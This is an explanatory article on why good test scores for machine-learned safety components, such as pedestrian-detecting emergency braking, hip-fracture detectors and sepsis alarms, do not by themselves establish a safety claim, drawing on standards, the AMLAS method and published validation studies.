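# Validating learned safety functions against specific hazards, and why good test scores do not establish a safety claim

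## Safety functions, hazards and safety claims

A learned safety function is a machine-learned component that a system relies on to prevent or limit a particular harm. In many recent cars, for example, a neural network detects pedestrians in camera images and passes its findings to automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes the car without the driver when a collision seems imminent. Developers test such a network on images kept out of its training, and the scores are often very good. A safety claim is instead about how often a specific dangerous event happens on the road under specific conditions. Getting from the scores to the claim takes a good deal of work, starting with defining terms that mostly predate machine learning.

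### What changes when the function is learned

Engineers define a safety function by the hazard it averts. They start from a hazard, decide how much risk from it people will tolerate, and add functions until the risk falls to that level. Each function must either work correctly or fail in a predictable way. For example, an airbag, roughly speaking, inflates when the car decelerates in a way that only a crash produces. Engineers can write that rule down, check that the software follows it, and then consider which parts might fail, such as a sensor or a wire.

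Nobody can write down the equivalent rule for "pedestrian", because people push prams, carry umbrellas and crouch to tie their shoes. So developers collect images, have people draw boxes around the pedestrians, and train a network to reproduce the boxes. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) concludes that the training examples are therefore the specification. Since nobody can collect every possible image, that specification is always incomplete. Safety then depends on the assumption that, roughly, an input between two training examples will get a response between theirs. The report warns that some learning algorithms have inherent difficulty with this.

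The other change is that the function can fail with no part of it broken. A car can drive at a person even when its processor runs the network exactly as its developers trained it. The International Organization for Standardization, ISO (2022), calls the cause a functional insufficiency. Either the specification left something out, such as an uncommon road sign, or the technology does not perform well enough, as when a sensor's range is too short.

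This weakens the usual argument that a system is safe. According to the IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, such arguments traditionally rely on proving that the system behaves deterministically and that this behaviour is always safe. A trained network is usually deterministic in the narrow sense that the same image produces the same output, but developers do not have a list of the images for which that output is wrong.

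Four standards divide up the ground, and their numbers turn up constantly in the literature:

- IEC 61508 covers the functional safety of electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems in all industries.
- ISO 26262, which ISO (2018) describes as the adaptation of IEC 61508 to road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when a vehicle's electronics malfunction.
- ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without any such malfunction, from functional insufficiencies, and ISO explicitly includes those of AI-based algorithms.
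- ISO/PAS 8800, published as ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers AI components in road vehicles, chiefly machine-learned ones.

The last three can all apply to learned AEB at once, because the camera can fail electrically, the network can fail to detect a person even when the camera works, and the network is an AI component.

### From the injury back to its trigger

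Suppose a car approaches a crossing at night while a woman is walking across with an umbrella that hides her head and shoulders. The network does not detect a pedestrian, so AEB does not brake. The driver is looking at the radio, and the car hits her.

The pedestrian's injury is the harm, a term that also covers damage to property or the environment. The car's failure to brake is the hazardous behaviour, meaning system behaviour that can lead to harm. ISO defines a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by hazardous behaviour of the vehicle; here, it is a car closing on a person without slowing down. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, so missing a pedestrian when the car is travelling at 50 km/h carries more risk than missing one at walking pace, even if both are equally likely.

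The umbrella is the triggering condition, the specific circumstance that sets off the system's reaction. The definition also allows combinations, so the triggering condition may have been the umbrella and the darkness together. A triggering condition has an effect only by activating an existing functional insufficiency, in this case the network's poor performance on people whose outline is partly hidden.

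In ISO's model, hazardous behaviour leads to harm only if the hazard can injure somebody in that situation and nobody controls it in time. If the driver had looked up and braked, the car's behaviour would have been just as hazardous, but the woman would have been unharmed. A count of injuries therefore leaves out most of what a safety engineer wants to know about. Drivers who stop watching the road because the car has AEB also increase the risk of harm without causing any missed detections. ISO classes this inattention as indirect misuse.

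The second hazardous behaviour of AEB is braking when there is nothing to brake for. ISO's example of a triggering condition is an AEB system that mistakes a road sign on a highway for a vehicle ahead and brakes. A driver following too closely to stop could then hit the car from behind. Both behaviours matter because developers can nearly always reduce one by accepting more of the other. A system that brakes on weaker evidence of an obstacle will miss fewer pedestrians but brake unnecessarily more often. A car can miss a pedestrian only when one is present, whereas it can brake unnecessarily at any moment of any journey. Judging whether an AEB system is safe therefore means answering at least two questions separately, in different units.

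The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions for which the designers specify the system: types of road, speeds, light, weather, and the state of the vehicle's own sensors. The term comes from automated driving but also applies to AEB. If the designers specify pedestrian braking for speeds up to 60 km/h, a failure at 90 km/h lies outside the ODD. It may still injure someone, but it does not contradict a claim that covers only lower speeds.

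### What the test scores measure

Suppose developers test the pedestrian network on 10,000 short video clips, of which 1,000 show a pedestrian in the car's path. The network gives each clip a score between 0 and 1. The developers pick a threshold, and any score above it counts as a detection. The table gives invented counts for three thresholds.

| Threshold | Pedestrian, detected | Pedestrian, missed | No pedestrian, "detected" | No pedestrian, no detection |
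|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 900 | 100 | 9 | 8,991 |
| 0.5 | 970 | 30 | 90 | 8,910 |
| 0.1 | 995 | 5 | 900 | 8,100 |

A missed pedestrian is a false negative. A detection where there is no pedestrian is a false positive.

**Recall** is the share of real pedestrians that the network detects. At the middle threshold it is 970 out of 1,000, or 97.0%.

**Precision** is the share of detections that are correct. At the same threshold the network makes 970 correct detections and 90 false ones, so precision is 970/1,060, or about 91.5%.

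The false positive rate is the share of empty clips in which the network detects a pedestrian: 90 out of 9,000, or 1%. Unlike precision, it does not depend on how many pedestrians the developers put in the test set. If one clip in a thousand showed a pedestrian instead of one in ten, the same network at the same threshold would have the same recall and false positive rate, but its precision would drop to about 9%.

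The table shows a trade-off between the two hazardous behaviours. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 cuts misses from 30 to 5 but multiplies false detections by ten.

**AUROC** (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds in one number. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate, with one point for each threshold. The three rows give recalls of 90%, 97% and 99.5% at false positive rates of 0.1%, 1% and 10%. If straight lines join these points to each other and to the bottom-left and top-right corners of the plot, the area underneath is about 0.995. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. AUROC is also the probability that a randomly chosen clip with a pedestrian gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clip without one, counting ties as half.

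AUROC is a reasonable measure of how well the network separates the two kinds of clip, but it is not well suited to judging a particular car, because it averages over all thresholds and the car runs at only one. In this example, about nine tenths of the area comes from thresholds at which the network raises a false detection in more than one empty clip in ten, and no manufacturer would set AEB to operate at those thresholds.

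### The form of a safety claim

A safety claim is a statement that a named hazardous behaviour stays below a stated rate, under stated conditions, with stated confidence. The rate comes from a decision about how much risk is acceptable (the acceptance criterion). Developers use that criterion to derive a pass mark for testing (the validation target). Confidence describes how hard the test is to pass by luck. At 95% confidence, a system whose true rate exceeded the limit would pass at most one time in twenty.

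A clean validation result is a good score on held-out test data with no problems flagged. The table shows the middle row of counts next to a claim about missed pedestrians. The figures in the claim are again invented.

| Part of the claim | Safety claim | Clean validation result |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous behaviour | The car does not brake for a pedestrian in its path | The network misses a pedestrian in a clip |
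| Conditions | City streets, 10 to 60 km/h, day and night, dry or raining | Whatever the test set happens to contain |
| Maximum rate | 1 in 10,000 encounters | No limit, only a measured 30 misses in 1,000 clips |
| Confidence | 95% | None stated |

Developers could, in principle, fill the gaps in the lower three rows by adding information. The gap in the top row is harder to fill because its two entries describe different events. A network that misses a pedestrian in one image may detect her in the next, a tenth of a second later, and the car stops in time. The network may also detect her too late for braking to help, but a test that only checks whether it detected her somewhere in the clip will still record a success.

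Unnecessary braking needs its own safety claim, with a rate per hour or per kilometre of driving. The test score can be badly misleading here. If each clip lasted ten seconds and the empty clips resembled ordinary driving, a false positive rate of 1% would mean a false detection about every 17 minutes. Most of these might never lead to braking, because AEB may require several detections in a row or agreement from a radar, but the false positive rate doesn't measure how many would.

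### Two engineering cultures

Recall and AUROC suit machine-learning researchers, who usually want to know whether one model is better than another. Safety engineers have traditionally had a different purpose. The National Academies committee's leading finding was that the two communities have different methods, standards and cultures, and must reconcile them before machine learning can deliver its promised benefits in safety-critical systems.

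*Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025) reports how committee members described the differences between machine learning and safety engineering when they presented the study. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, said that machine learning has generally focused on average-case accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case, particularly where the risk is high. George Pappas of the University of Pennsylvania, who chaired the committee, said that safety engineers restrict the domain until they can reach the performance they need, which is what an ODD does, while machine-learning researchers try to build a model that works everywhere.

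According to the National Academies study, much machine-learning research tests the model alone, usually only for accuracy on its task, whereas a safety case needs evidence about the whole system in the place where people will use it. The committee describes machine-learning researchers as apparently ready to enter safety-critical fields without examining all the risks. It also notes that some safety standards forbid certain uses of machine learning outright. These are the committee's broad judgements about practice up to the end of 2024.

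The study compares the 97.0% accuracy of a leading image classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, with an error rate of 10⁻⁹, which it calls a common baseline for safety-critical systems. The classifier's error rate is 30 million times that baseline, but this ratio is meaningful only if both rates use the same unit. The 97.0%, which comes from a 2019 paper, is a share of pictures, and the study gives no unit for the 10⁻⁹. In IEC 61508, a figure of that size is the lower limit of the strictest band for functions in continuous operation, where it means dangerous failures per hour. Errors per picture can't be compared directly with dangerous failures per hour, because a missed clip doesn't necessarily mean that a car fails to brake. The gap is surely enormous, but its size can't be calculated from those two numbers.

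The committee proposes that engineers design a system that reaches the low rate even though its learned parts do not, for instance by adding radar or lidar (laser ranging) that still works when the camera fails, or by having the network report its own uncertainty so that the car can slow down. How many errors the network may make then depends on which errors the rest of the car can catch. A developer has to work out this limit from the hazard before deciding whether a test score is good enough.

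## From a hazard to a requirement that can be tested

To work out how many errors a network may make, engineers first list what the car could do wrong and how badly it could hurt someone, which they call a hazard analysis. They turn each hazard into a requirement on the whole car, then decide what the network must do for the car to meet it. They use the network's requirement to specify the test data, then set the result that counts as a pass. In these steps, engineers translate statements about injuries into statements about braking, and then into statements about boxes drawn on an image. If one translation is wrong, a dangerous network can still pass the final test.

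### The AMLAS method

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York (2021) set out the best-known version of this chain in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. Their method mainly covers models that learn from labelled examples before release and not afterwards. Its six stages are scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage ends with a written argument and supporting evidence, which together form the assurance case for the learned component. If verification reveals a problem, the developers go back to the stage that caused it.

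One pedestrian requirement is the example throughout the early stages. The first version, which doesn't mention machine learning, requires the component to identify pedestrians on or near a crossing in their correct position when the car is 50 metres away from it. Because the network outputs boxes, the second version defines "correct position" as a limit on box size. No box may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole person. The third version adds that the network must find the position to within 5 pixels and detect people with an accuracy of at least 0.93, whatever their pose and across a defined range of lighting.

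When engineers set such numbers, they can count to some extent on the driver and on other sensors, but then they have to allow for people's tendency to trust automation too much.

Developers next set requirements for the data, which should be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. They must define each term concretely. For a car's camera, "relevant" might mean images taken from the camera's height on the car, and "complete" might mean images in sunlight, under cloud and under street lighting. Hawkins and colleagues illustrate a lack of balance with DeepMind's model for detecting acute kidney failure, which learned from data on patients who were 93.6% male, although doctors would use it for women too. The developers then divide the data into three sets and keep one, the verification data, out of training altogether.

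Test data that match real driving conditions may still contain few of the situations in which a network fails. *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) therefore proposes choosing test data that are likely to expose defects. Developers derive a target from the safety requirements, such as how many combinations of conditions the data must include, and add images until they reach it. They then check that the new images lower the network's score, which happened with both components tested, one for stop signs and one for railway tracks. A test set built this way is good at finding weaknesses, but the network's score on it no longer estimates how often the network fails in ordinary driving.

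AMLAS does not cover how to set the requirements on the whole car, including the tolerable risk. Those have to come from the ordinary safety process, which may take a rate from accident statistics. The assurance case for the network explicitly states the assumption that those requirements are right. AMLAS also has no formula for deriving a figure like 0.93 from a tolerable rate of injuries.

### SMIRK, a worked example

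In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) applied all six stages of AMLAS to SMIRK, a pedestrian AEB system that exists only in a driving simulator. The team, from Swedish research institutes and companies, published its code, images and whole assurance case, and believes this was the first complete use of AMLAS by people other than its inventors. When the team wrote, ISO 21448 was still a draft and ISO/PAS 8800 a future project. ISO has since published both.

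The hazard analysis identified two hazards. The team rated a missed pedestrian as very severe but highly controllable, because the driver can still brake. It rated unnecessary braking, or "ghost braking", as somewhat less severe, though possibly fatal, and almost impossible for the driver to control.

The whole system must brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The "if" covers missed pedestrians and the "only if" covers ghost braking. The team derived two requirements for the learned component from this one. The component must identify a pedestrian whenever the radar puts the time to collision (the time until impact if nobody changes speed or direction) below four seconds, and it must reject input that does not resemble its training data.

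The team deliberately kept the ODD very narrow. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who either stands still or moves in a straight line. When the radar detects an object on a collision course, one network checks the latest camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, the main part of what the team calls a safety cage, blocks the braking if the image differs too much from the training data.

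Engineers who had not helped develop the detector then tested it on 208,884 new images. These showed three simulated people who were not in the training data: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. The table gives four of the numerical requirements and the detector's results.

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections per image, within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
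| Missed pedestrians per image, within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image, within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five frames with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The denominator in the first row is all images, including a few thousand without a pedestrian. Recall in the usual sense was about 98% with the safety cage. The system easily met the other two requirements, on position error and speed.

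Borg and colleagues' own counts give some reason to doubt their conclusion that SMIRK meets every requirement. As first written, the fourth requirement is that 99% of five-frame sequences contain no more than one miss, so at most 1% may contain more. The test raised that limit to 3%, and SMIRK passed with 2.3%, which is too high for the requirement as written.

The team also reported results for eight slices, or subsets, of the test data, such as women, children and running pedestrians. One slice held 1,031 images of people partly outside the camera's view, as when somebody steps in from the side. With the safety cage on, SMIRK missed 226 of them, or 22%. The team expected a low score because detectors are known to have difficulty with partly hidden people, and it recorded the weakness in a log of erroneous behaviour. The slice did not count as a failure, because the 7% limit applied to all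 images within 50 metres as a whole. However, another SMIRK requirement is adequate performance in every situation within the ODD, which surely includes people walking into view. The team checked the children's slice against the numerical limits, and it passed, but the team reports no such check for the slice of partly visible people.

The safety cage cut false positives enough to meet the third requirement but added 2,762 misses, all within 50 metres. In the slice counts, 2,546 of these misses were images of the construction worker. If the three people appear equally often at that range, SMIRK missed about 8% of his images, above the 7% limit. He had not appeared in the training data, and the cage is designed to reject inputs that look unfamiliar. The average miss rate across all three people was only 3.2% because the cage rejected the woman and the child much less often.

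The team counted a detection as a false positive if the network's box overlapped too little with the true one. With the cage on, most of the remaining false positives were distant children in badly fitting boxes, so braking for them would not be ghost braking. The test for real ghost braking was rather weak. The team drove SMIRK at spheres, cubes, cones and pyramids, and it never braked for any of them, but a simulator contains only the objects someone has put in it. The team warns that this limits the variety of things a detector could mistake for a person.

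Finally, the team ran the complete system through 25 scenarios with a pedestrian. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all of them and so passed, but in two the car still hit the pedestrian. In one of these, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, which had barely slowed when it struck her. To pass, the system only had to brake, which is a fair test of the missed-pedestrian hazard but would be a poor test of a claim about injuries.

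### What counts as one test

SMIRK's fourth requirement concerns runs of frames because a car's camera captures the same pedestrian in many frames as the car approaches. The test unit, or what counts as one trial, could be a frame, a run of frames or a whole encounter, and the choice can greatly change the apparent failure rate.

Suppose a network misses a pedestrian in 5% of frames, and the car brakes in time if the network detects her in at least one frame out of five. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing her in all five is 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million. Now suppose that whatever hides her in the first frame, such as an umbrella, also hides her in the other four. The chance of missing her in all five is then 5%. The network's per-frame score is the same in both cases, but the car fails to brake in time 160,000 times as often in the second.

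Real systems probably fall somewhere in between. For example, the network might never detect 1% of pedestrians and miss the rest independently in 4% of frames. Its miss rate per frame is still about 5%, but it fails in 1% of encounters, nearly all of them with the pedestrians it never detects. Developers could then cut the 4% to 1% and report a much lower miss rate per frame, but the car would hit almost exactly as many people as before.

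SMIRK's results show this clustering even in constant good weather. The detector alone missed 0.14% of the frames that showed a pedestrian within 80 metres. If those misses were independent, about 0.002% of five-frame runs would contain two or more. The team found two or more in 0.13% of runs, roughly 70 times as many. The test was also smaller than the number of images suggests, because all the pedestrian images came from 1,848 simulated walks, and neighbouring frames of a walk are nearly identical.

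The rule for combining frames, like the detection threshold, shifts the balance between the two hazards. Suppose the network detects a nonexistent pedestrian in 1% of empty frames, independently each time. If one detection in five frames is enough to brake, about 5% of empty five-frame runs would cause false braking. Requiring three detections in five would reduce that to about 1 in 100,000, but it would raise the chance of missing a real pedestrian from 3 in 10 million to about 1 in 860, again assuming independence.

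The safest choice is to test in the same unit as the safety claim. For missed pedestrians, the unit is an encounter, which might start when the time to collision falls below four seconds and count as a failure if the car has not braked by the last moment when braking would help. For ghost braking, it is an hour or a kilometre of driving. Scores per frame still help developers find what is wrong with a network. To use them in a safety claim, developers would also have to measure how misses cluster, which involves most of the work of testing whole encounters.

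### Deriving the number: an example from aviation

The SMIRK team took the 93% figure from the example in AMLAS, rather than deriving it from a tolerable number of collisions, and then checked that a system built to meet it worked in the simulator. A proper derivation is easier in aviation, where engineers traditionally give each kind of failure a maximum probability, called a quantitative safety objective, which is lower for failures with worse consequences.

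Until now they have applied these objectives to hardware. For software they have relied on a rigorous development process, without estimating a failure probability. Learned components may need both approaches, but there is little guidance. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has published guidance on machine learning for systems that assist a human, which *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes as the agency's first usable guidance on the subject. Pai (2025) observes in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that even the 2024 edition does not explain how to turn a safety objective into a requirement on a model.

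Pai works through a case that resembles AEB, in which a network detects "No Entry" signs while an aircraft taxis and alerts the pilots to them. The derivation goes as follows.

1. A malfunction of the alert counts as minor, because the pilots are looking for the signs themselves. The objective for a minor failure is at most 1 in 1,000 per flight hour.
2. A fault tree, which breaks a failure down into its possible causes, shares out this allowance. After an adjustment for the number of signs on a typical flight, the learned component may miss a sign in at most 2 out of 10,000 taxi operations.
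3. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, and the network must detect a sign from at most 85 metres away. The pilot's three-second reaction uses up about 46 metres and braking another 20, which leaves little more than a second for detection. Pai allows 12 images.
4. The component reports a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of the 12 images, so it fails if the network misses the sign in 7 or more.
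5. If misses are independent, the chance of 7 or more stays within the objective as long as the network misses the sign in no more than 12.4% of images. Pai rounds this down to 10% for safety.

A network with a recall of only 90% can therefore be good enough for a system that is allowed to fail once in 5,000 operations. At that recall, the calculation gives about one failure in 20,000 operations.

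The weak point is the assumption of independence, because successive images of the same runway are correlated, as Pai acknowledges. He therefore says engineers may use the calculation to set requirements but not to verify them, and must test the finished component on realistic sequences. This is reasonable as long as nobody treats the 10% limit as sufficient by itself. A network that missed the same tenth of signs in every image would meet the limit and still fail at one sign in ten, which is 500 times the objective. The requirement in step 2 is the one that protects the aircraft, and it needs its own test. Pai also leaves false alerts for later work and acknowledges that the present requirements are too optimistic because they don't account for them.

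The method could also work for cars, but an AEB developer would first have to decide what rate is tolerable. That rate would have to be far stricter than the one for aircraft, because missing a pedestrian is much more serious than failing to alert pilots who are already looking out of the window.

### Weighting errors by the harm they could do

So far every miss has counted the same, but a miss at 70 metres usually matters less than one at 20, because the network will have more chances to detect the pedestrian. SMIRK uses cut-offs, so errors beyond 80 metres do not count. A finer method weights each error by distance or time. Developers multiply the number of misses in each band by that band's weight, add up the results, and divide by the total number of pedestrians, weighted the same way.

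The following table gives invented results for two networks, each of which misses 30 pedestrians out of 1,000.

| Time to collision | Pedestrians | Missed by network A | Missed by network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2 seconds | 200 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 to 4 seconds | 300 | 20 | 6 |
| Over 4 seconds | 500 | 8 | 18 |

With weights of 10, 3 and 1 from the top row down, network A has a weighted miss rate of 2.59% and network B 2.82%, so A looks safer. If the first weight is 5 instead of 10, the rates are 3.25% for A and 2.75% for B, so B looks safer. Both sets of weights seem sensible, and it is hard to see how an experiment could show which is better.

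Stopping distance determines part of the answer. At 50 km/h, a car that decelerates at 8 metres per second squared needs about 12 metres to stop. Once it is less than about 0.9 seconds from a pedestrian, braking can soften the impact but not prevent it. The weight given to a miss should therefore be highest just before that point, when a detection could still prevent the collision, rather than keep rising as the car gets closer.

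Severity is harder to turn into a number. Hawkins and colleagues point out that misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 is less serious than misreading it as 70. Few people would dispute that ranking, but a score that combines ghost braking and missed pedestrians also has to specify how many cases of ghost braking are as bad as one missed pedestrian. Choosing that number means judging whom to put at risk, because ghost braking endangers the people in the car and those behind it.

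A fair argument for weighting is that an unweighted score also contains a judgement, that all errors are equally bad, which nobody believes. Developers also use weights without thinking of them as safety decisions. The SMIRK team trained its detector with software that chooses the best version of a network by a weighted score, with 90% of the weight on an average that rewards tightly fitting boxes. The team replaced this score with a simpler measure, and lists among its lessons that such a score determines important trade-offs, so everyone on a project needs to agree on it.

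Weighted scores are useful for comparing versions of a network during development, provided that developers check whether the ranking holds under several sets of weights. They are less suitable as a pass rule, because good results at long range can offset misses at short range. Separate limits for each hazard and distance band prevent this. With separate limits, somebody must also justify each one openly, including how many people stepping into view a car may fail to detect.

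## Why a good average score does not imply the claim

Developers who test a pedestrian network may be tempted to reason as follows. The network detects 98.7% of the pedestrians in data it has never seen, so it will detect about 98.7% of them on the road, and the hazard of not braking for them is therefore under control. This inference needs six premises:

1. The test data resemble the conditions in which people will use the system.
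2. Easy cases do not swamp the dangerous ones.
3. All errors cost about the same.
4. The labels are right.
5. Nobody used the test set to guide development.
6. Networks with equal scores behave alike in conditions that the test left out.

Much of the best evidence against these premises comes from hospitals, where researchers can check a diagnosis or an alarm against what later happened to the patient. The best-known studies date from 2019 to 2022, and newer work has mostly confirmed their findings.

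### Test data that differ from operation

Developers usually take their test set from the same source as their training data, such as the same hospitals or the same fleet of cars. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) explain in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that such a test establishes the model's aggregate performance on future data from that same source. It does not establish how the model will perform at a new hospital or in a new city, because those are different sources.

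Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022), in *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, studied a network that detects hip fractures in X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia. On 200 fractured and 200 unfractured hips from that hospital, its AUROC was 0.994, compared with 0.969 for five radiologists. Its sensitivity, the medical term for recall, was 95.5% at the chosen threshold. The team then ran the network at the same threshold on 81 X-rays from Stanford in California. The AUROC barely changed, at 0.980, but the network missed 10 of 40 fractures, so its sensitivity fell to 75.0%. The team concluded that this drop in sensitivity would make the network clinically unusable there.

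Both results can be true because AUROC depends only on how the network ranks the images. If every score drops at the new hospital, the fractures can still rank above the healthy hips while many fall below a fixed threshold. To detect more than 95% of the Stanford fractures, the team had to lower the threshold from 0.62 to 0.0001. With only 40 fractures in the sample, the true sensitivity at the original threshold could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to 87%, but even 87% is well below the Adelaide figure.

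The Epic Sepsis Model is an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, released it in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 in its documentation and other data, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. At Michigan's threshold, the alarm detected a third of the sepsis cases. It went off for 18% of all patients, and only about one alert in eight was correct, according to Patient Safety Solutions' summary of the results.

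Epic released a second version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems, each of which had first tuned the model on its own past patients. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, this time broadly in line with Epic's own 0.83 to 0.86. But the threshold needed for a given detection rate varied between systems. To detect 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan would have to set the alarm at 14 on a scale of 0 to 100, and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37.

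A test can also leave out patients the system will be used on. In the first hour, the new version gives no reliable score until a blood count is available, so the study excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. They made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, so detecting 60% of the others means detecting about 42% of all sepsis cases there.

Studies also commonly count each patient once, although the alarm rates each patient every 15 minutes. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026), a preprint on the same second version, compares the usual method with judging the predictions hour by hour. The usual method takes the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis for patients who develop it, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. Clinicians could not do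 this at the bedside, because it requires knowing when the sepsis will start. On 31,951 stays in the Boston area, the AUROC was 0.86 with the usual method but 0.62 hour by hour, and the number of false alerts for every true one rose from 6 to 24.

Hospitals often mute an alarm temporarily after it goes off. With eight hours of muting, the AUROC fell to 0.53, hardly better than guessing. Tuttle and colleagues think this is probably because early false alerts silence later alerts that matter. The four-system study recommends muting to reduce the number of alerts, and it found a smaller penalty for judging each prediction separately, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 over a 12-hour horizon. The Boston hospitals used the model without local tuning, which may partly explain the disagreement. Either way, a hospital that plans to mute the alarm should test it with muting on.

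### Dangerous cases outnumbered by easy ones

Even a test set that matches the road perfectly can give a reassuring average. Here are invented results for 10,000 encounters with pedestrians.

| Encounters | Number | Recall | Missed | Share of misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good light | 9,800 | 99.5% | 49 | 38% |
| Dark clothing, unlit street | 200 | 60% | 80 | 62% |
| All | 10,000 | 98.7% | 129 | 100% |

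The dark encounters are 2% of the total but account for 62% of the misses. They have little effect on the average. A network that never detected anyone on an unlit street, and was perfect everywhere else, would score 98.0%. Suppose a new version cuts misses in good light from 49 to 20 but raises misses in the dark from 80 to 100. Its overall recall is 98.8%, and a developer who looked only at that number would release it as an improvement.

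These developers know which encounters took place in the dark, but developers do not always know the relevant subsets of their data. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes hidden stratification, where the data contain subsets nobody has recognised, so a model can fail on one of them without anyone noticing.

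Their most worrying case is a network that detects pneumothorax, a leak of air around the lung that can make it collapse. Its training and test data came from a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays, and its AUROC of 0.87 matched earlier published results. A radiologist reviewed its errors and found that many of the patients it missed had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The team then labelled the pneumothorax cases in the test set by whether a drain was visible. The AUROC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Weighted by group size, these figures average about 0.91 rather than 0.87, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the network almost certainly does worse on patients without a drain.

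The network had apparently learned, at least in part, to recognise the drain used to treat a pneumothorax. This worked well on average because 80% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain. But doctors had already diagnosed and treated those patients. The network did worst on untreated patients, who most needed a diagnosis because an untreated pneumothorax can kill.

The same paper reports that, on a larger set of 643 fractures, the Adelaide hip-fracture network had an overall sensitivity of 98.1%, but only 91.1% for fractures labelled cervical, which run through the neck of the thigh bone. Cervical fractures were an eighth of the total, but the published rates imply that they accounted for about 7 of the 12 misses. That share of misses is close to the one in the invented pedestrian example.

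Checking known groups does not always reveal the problem. In the 2022 hip study, the team compared results by age, sex and type of fracture and found no obvious anomaly. A radiologist then examined every error and noticed that deformed bones, for instance from Paget's disease, appeared disproportionately often among them. Six of the 400 images showed such bones, and the network got three wrong, an error rate of 50% compared with 2.5% overall. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 88%, and the team presents the finding as exploratory.

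In the planned comparison, the radiologists had a higher AUROC than the network in only one group, subtle fractures, with 0.982 against 0.964. The team makes little of this, but subtle fractures are the main reason that doctors miss some broken hips on the first X-ray, so they are surely the ones a hospital would most want help with. The test included only nine, too few to settle whether the radiologists are better at finding them.

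Researchers in 2026 still treat hidden stratification as an open problem. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that failures in medical imaging do not always correspond to the patient information developers have. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that sorting images by recorded attributes cannot expose failures caused by unrecorded properties of the image.

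Algorithms can help by grouping similar images. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried this in 2019, drains appeared in 17% of the pneumothorax cases in a group with many errors and in 84% of those in a group with few. On a collection of bone X-rays, however, the method failed to separate the types they were interested in. The 2026 chest X-ray paper suggests that such methods struggle partly because they group images by the network's internal representation, and training pushes the network to ignore the kind of irrelevant variation that may be causing the failures.

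### Errors with unequal costs

In the invented pedestrian test, suppose that 5% of the misses in good light are fatal but 20% of those on unlit streets are, because drivers there are less likely to see the pedestrian and brake themselves. Unlit streets, which account for 62% of the misses, would then account for 87% of the deaths.

AUROC has a further problem when some errors are worse than others. In the Boston sepsis study, AUROC was lowest among age groups for patients over 69, at 0.75, and highest for those under 34, at 0.87. Yet at the threshold used, the alarm detected 67% of sepsis cases in the older group and only 35% in the younger one. Young patients' scores are mostly so low that even those who develop sepsis often stay below the threshold. Older patients get far more false alerts, with the alarm going off for about a third of those without sepsis.

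Which age group the alarm serves worse therefore depends on how much worse a missed case is than a false alert, which the AUROC doesn't measure. For this reason, *Transforming sepsis management*, a review of sepsis prediction, calls for sensitivity and precision at the thresholds hospitals would use.

### Wrong labels

A test score measures agreement with the labels, and labels can be less accurate for some groups of images than for others. MURA, a public collection of bone and joint X-rays, labels each image as normal or abnormal. When a radiologist rechecked the images, only 60% of those showing degenerative joint disease had been labeled abnormal. A network that correctly flagged the other 40% would score lower for doing so. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.76 on this disease and 0.91 overall, but we can't tell from those figures how much of the gap comes from the network's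 errors and how much from the labels. They doubt that this case matters much clinically, since the disease is rarely urgent.

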